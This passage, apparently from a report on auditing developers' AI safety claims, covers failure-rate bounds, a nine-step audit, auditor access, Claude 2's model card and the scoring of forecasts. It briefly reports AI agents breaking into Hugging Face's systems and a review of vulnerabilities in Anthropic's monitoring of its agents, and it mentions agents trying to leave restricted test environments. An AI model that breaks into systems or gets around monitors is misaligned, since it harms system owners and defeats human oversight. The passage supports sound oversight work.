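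Another field records the strongest claim that the test supports. The table gives Kaur's requirements when the unsafe failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable system fails half as often. The last column applies the same method to the agent, for which an acceptable system fails a tenth as often as an unsafe one.

| Claim | Clean trials needed, half as often | Clean trials needed, a tenth as often |
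|---|---|---|
| An upper bound at 95% confidence | Any number | Any number |
| The odds of being unsafe fall by half | 1,386 | 770 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 4,602 | 2,558 |
| An unsafe system passes less than 5% of the time | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 9,204 | 5,115 |

The agent's developer can claim a tenfold fall in the odds from 3,000 independent sessions only because it set a demanding standard for "acceptable". When failures are too rare for any feasible benchmark to detect, Kaur would have the developer state that clean results cannot certify the model and name the other evidence it relies on.

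### The audit in nine steps

An auditor should check the counts before the interpretation, because a fault in the counts changes every later figure. Each hypothetical fault below is a separate change to the original statement.

1. Recompute the bound from the raw logs, not from the developer's summary. A fault could be as simple as duplicate entries. If 150 of the 3,000 sessions are copies, the remaining 2,850 give a bound of about 1 in 950, and "below 1 in 1,000" is no longer true.

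2. Confirm the unit. The fault to look for is a trial that is smaller than the unit in the claim. If the developer cut 1,000 long conversations into three parts each and called every part a session, the bound per conversation is only about 1 in 330.

3. Estimate the correlation between trials. Tasks that differ only in names and wording are a warning sign. Since a clean run says nothing about clustering, the auditor can run an unsafe reference agent on the same tasks.

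4. Compare the plan with what the developer ran. The auditor checks the dated plan against the number of sessions, the stopping rule, the definition of failure and the version of the agent. One fault would be narrowing the definition of "unsafe action" after the first sessions. Another, which *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to disclose, is reporting results from a different version than the one they release.

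5. Look for discarded runs by comparing the list of runs with session numbers and computing bills. If the developer paid for 9,000 sessions and reported 3,000, it may have chosen the best of three tests, which would give an unsafe agent a 14% chance of a clean result. Missing sessions matter too. If the developer excluded 30 that crashed and every crash hid an unsafe action, the bound would be about 1 in 74.

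6. Rerun a sample. An agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions would fail at least twice in 300 new ones only 4% of the time, so two failures would cast serious doubt on the claim. A single failure would happen too often by chance to refute it. However, the auditor should add it to the original result, which gives one failure in 3,300 sessions and a bound of about 1 in 700.

7. Vary the prior, and check the records behind it. Suppose the developer left out an eleventh agent, also unsafe, because it considered the agent not comparable. Including it raises the prior to 27% and the posterior to 2.5%, which is too high for release even at a loss ratio of 50.

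8. Check that the test population matches the claim. If payments make up 20% of real sessions but only 30 of the 3,000 in the test, the agent could be failing in almost 10% of payments without the test showing it. The 95% bound for real use would be about 1 in 53.

9. Reduce the claim to what the evidence supports. The fault here is a developer that discloses a problem in a footnote and leaves the headline figure unchanged.

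Suppose the auditor finds, at the third step, that the sessions are clustered as in the earlier example, with ten variants each of 300 scenarios and a correlation of 0.1. The bound is then about 1 in 700, and an unsafe agent would pass 12% of the time. The clean run is now only 6.6 times as probable from an acceptable agent as from an unsafe one, so the developer can claim that the odds fell by half but not by a factor of ten. Its posterior becomes 3.6%. The auditor could approve this wording:

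> "We observed no unsafe action in 3,000 sessions based on 300 scenarios. Allowing for the similarity between sessions, the failure rate is below about 1 in 700 at 95% confidence. We estimate a 3.6% probability that the agent is unsafe, starting from a prior probability of 20%."

Auditors may also want to check the scoring by rereading some sessions, though this is less effective than it seems. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026), a study of whether an assistant can delete information from its memory, used an AI judge to flag outputs that disclosed such information. Human reviewers read 19 flagged outputs and 19 that the judge had cleared. They confirmed 15 of the flagged outputs, rejected three and found one ambiguous. None of the cleared outputs contained a disclosure.

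That is a good result, but it rests on only 19 cleared outputs, so the judge could still be missing disclosures in up to 15% of the outputs it clears. An auditor who reread 300 of the agent's sessions and found no missed failures could only rule out missed failures in more than 1% of sessions, which is ten times the bound being checked. The auditor would have to reread all 3,000 sessions to confirm the bound this way, but could check it with far fewer by planting known failures.

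The study also warns against calculating a disclosure rate from the reviewed outputs. Dividing 15 by 38 gives 39%, but that figure depends mainly on how many flagged outputs the reviewers chose to read.

### How much access the auditor needs

Auditors can carry out some of these steps with logs alone, but they need access to the system for others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained simulated auditors with different amounts of each resource. When the task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing model helped more than access to the model's internal workings. Internal access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect whether the developer had reported the model's real response or its response to a different input.

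Estimating a failure rate resembles the task with the two groups, so an auditor with limited bargaining power should probably ask for more sessions before asking for access to the model's internals. Internal access becomes more valuable if the auditor suspects that the developer is substituting responses. Both experiments used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to a large agent.

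In practice, auditors have had less access than this procedure assumes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Under those terms, an auditor could recompute the agent's bound but could not rerun a sample.

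A small review can find faults, but finding none would be weak evidence that a system has none. Earlier in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and explaining any refusal. An auditor's report should list the steps that a refusal prevented.

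### A historical case: Claude 2

An auditor could apply the same steps to Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, the earlier example from Kaur. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of such responses is 2.8%.

The auditor finds the problem when confirming the unit, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

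The card contains one clue about the correlation. On one of the four prompts, about half of the model's responses were harmful. If that means two or three of the five, and the other three prompts each led to between one and five harmful responses, the total was between 5 and 18. The observed rate per response was therefore between 0.3% and 1.1%, and the card does not contain enough information to narrow it further.

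Anthropic could have solved this by reporting how many prompts produced no harmful responses, how many produced one, and so on up to five. If two prompts had produced one each, one had produced three and one had produced all five, the total would be 10, or 0.6% of responses. From those counts, an auditor could have calculated a correlation of about 0.65 between responses to the same prompt, which would mean the 1,640 responses provide as much information as about 460 independent ones.

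The evidence supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that if Claude 2 answers each prompt five times, fewer than 2.8% of prompts like these will produce any response judged more harmful than the refusal. This bound is still informative, but it is not a rate per response and does not cover ordinary use.

The public announcement gave an auditor even less to work with. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) described the model as "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 on a large set of harmful prompts, with no counts next to the claim. The number of prompts matters a lot because, if the older model had failed on eight of 328 prompts and the new one on four, two equally safe models would show a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

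More recent reporting is somewhat better. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. This description gives the unit (a session) and an approximate count. It refers readers to the system card for details, where an auditor would look for the number of separate scenarios, the number of sessions flagged for each behaviour, and any check of the AI reviewer against human judgment.

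### Scoring a developer's past estimates

An audit examines one statement, but a regulator that receives several from the same developer can also compare the developer's past probabilities with what happened. A common method is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

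Suppose one developer had given each of the ten earlier agents a 20% chance of being unsafe, and another had given each a 5% chance. Two were unsafe, so the developers' Brier scores would be 0.16 and 0.18. Ten agents are too few to show which developer was right. If the true chance were 5%, two or more of the ten would be unsafe about 9% of the time.

If someone was detecting failures, it would become clear soon after release whether each agent was unsafe or acceptable. At 10 million sessions a year, an unsafe agent would take about 27 unsafe actions a day and an acceptable one about three. However, the developer holds back the agents it considers most dangerous, so they never produce this evidence. The developer should record an estimate for every agent before testing begins and keep testing some of the agents it does not release.

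This method fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose one company puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% under the first estimate and 99.9% under the second, so ten such years would barely help to distinguish them. Ruling out 1 in 100 at 95% confidence would take 299 years without a catastrophe. As long as no catastrophe happened, the Brier score would favour the lower estimate, and a company that claimed the probability was zero would have a perfect score.

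Combining the records of many companies does not help much. Kaur calculates that 250 trials would all be free of harm 97.5% of the time if the chance of harm per trial were 1 in 10,000, and 99.8% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000. If each trial is one year at one company, 250 trials would take 25 companies a decade, and an auditor could barely use the results to distinguish two estimates that differ by a factor of ten. The trials may also not be independent, since companies use similar methods and could share a weakness.

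A regulator can instead score forecasts of more frequent events that might come before a catastrophe. It could ask a company what share of planted attacks its monitors will catch next quarter, or how many times its agents will try to leave a restricted test environment. The EU's code of practice already requires companies to forecast when their models will pass certain risk tiers, and the AI Office could score those forecasts. A company that is often wrong about such events deserves less trust when it estimates the probability of a catastrophe. A good record justifies only somewhat more trust, because a catastrophe could have a cause that none of the forecasts covered.
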